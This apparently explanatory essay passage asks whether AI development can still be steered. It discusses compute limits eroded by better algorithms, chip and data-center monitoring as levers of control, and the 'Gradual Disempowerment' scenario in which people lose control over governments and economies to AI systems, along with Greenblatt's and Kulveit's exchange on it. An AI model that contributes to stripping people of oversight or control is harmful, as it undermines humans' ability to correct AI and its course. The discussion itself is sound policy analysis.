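| World politics changes | More countries lead in AI, or the United States and China go to war | Difficult |

All five of the nearly irreversible developments involve knowledge or software. Once researchers worldwide know a better algorithm, nobody can make them forget it, whereas French cities could build new tram lines.

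Better algorithms threaten the plan most directly. Estimates suggest that they cut the computing needed to reach a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today. At the slower rate, 100 chips could train an equal model in the same time after a little more than six years. At the faster rate, that would be possible in less than two years. A limit set today would therefore have to keep falling.

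Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, and concludes that governments should act early. That conclusion assumes the danger is serious, since the same uncertainty could justify waiting if early action were expensive. Most of the measures proposed for now, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report what their models can do, are fairly cheap. The ratings are one researcher's judgements and apply to a strict worldwide ban. A country could require safety tests or impose liability without most of the machinery such a ban would need.

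### What governments can still control

The historical levers fit AI best in the chip industry. Advanced chips depend on a few factories and machine makers, much as leaded gasoline depended on a handful of additive makers. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers, and training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts with its cooling and networking, 100,000 of them need 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes use. Inspectors could look for such a site in satellite images and power records.

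Refiners could replace the lead in gasoline, but AI's benefits depend on the same chips as its risks. Barnett's plan tries to limit the risks and keep the benefits by restricting training while letting people use existing models, much as regulators removed lead but let drivers keep their cars. This would fail if running an existing model for longer or adapting it made it dangerous.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give another reason to doubt that time is running out. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they think how fast AI changes society will depend more on people and organisations than on the models' abilities. A hospital has to retrain staff, settle who is liable and change its procedures before a better model makes much difference. On this view, reforming institutions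 and making society more resilient would do more good than racing to stop the technology.

This argument is persuasive for most of the economy, where older systems also spread slowly. It is less reassuring about a dangerous model that a small group could use without waiting for hospitals or offices to adapt. An organisation that takes ten years to build its work around AI may also need as long to give it up.

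### Whether dependence removes the choice

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any sudden disaster or hostile AI. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI could do the work, fight and generate the tax revenue, they would have less reason to care what people wanted. Each step might look sensible, because a company that refused to use AI would lose business to one that did. Economic power could then influence laws and culture, making it harder for voters to use any one of the three to correct the others.

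*Gradual Disempowerment* goes further than Feenberg's argument about cars. Americans who built their cities around driving lost a convenient alternative, but they kept their votes and their value as workers. In the paper's scenario, people might still want to reverse course but no longer have the means.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied on the forum LessWrong that this outcome is unlikely if developers can cheaply build AI that does what its owner intends, because people could then ask their own AI systems to warn them and defend their interests. He worried more that a few people would use AI to seize power. Kulveit answered that such replies tend to move the problem elsewhere, for example by relying on governments to fix the economy without explaining why governments would still respond to citizens. Greenblatt's reply works best if ordinary people own capable AI and keep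 some political power, which is the point in dispute.

The paper describes a mechanism but does not measure how far it has progressed. In late 2026 voters could still act against the industry, and did in nearly all of November's local ballots on data centers. Barnett expects job losses and misuse to turn some of the public against AI, which would offset part of the dependence.

Believing that people must adapt to AI can also weaken resistance to it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) criticises American politicians for describing AI as an outside force that people must adapt to. Bernie Sanders, one of its examples, wants a shorter working week and higher taxes on the rich in response to AI. Those policies would change who benefits from AI without changing what companies build.
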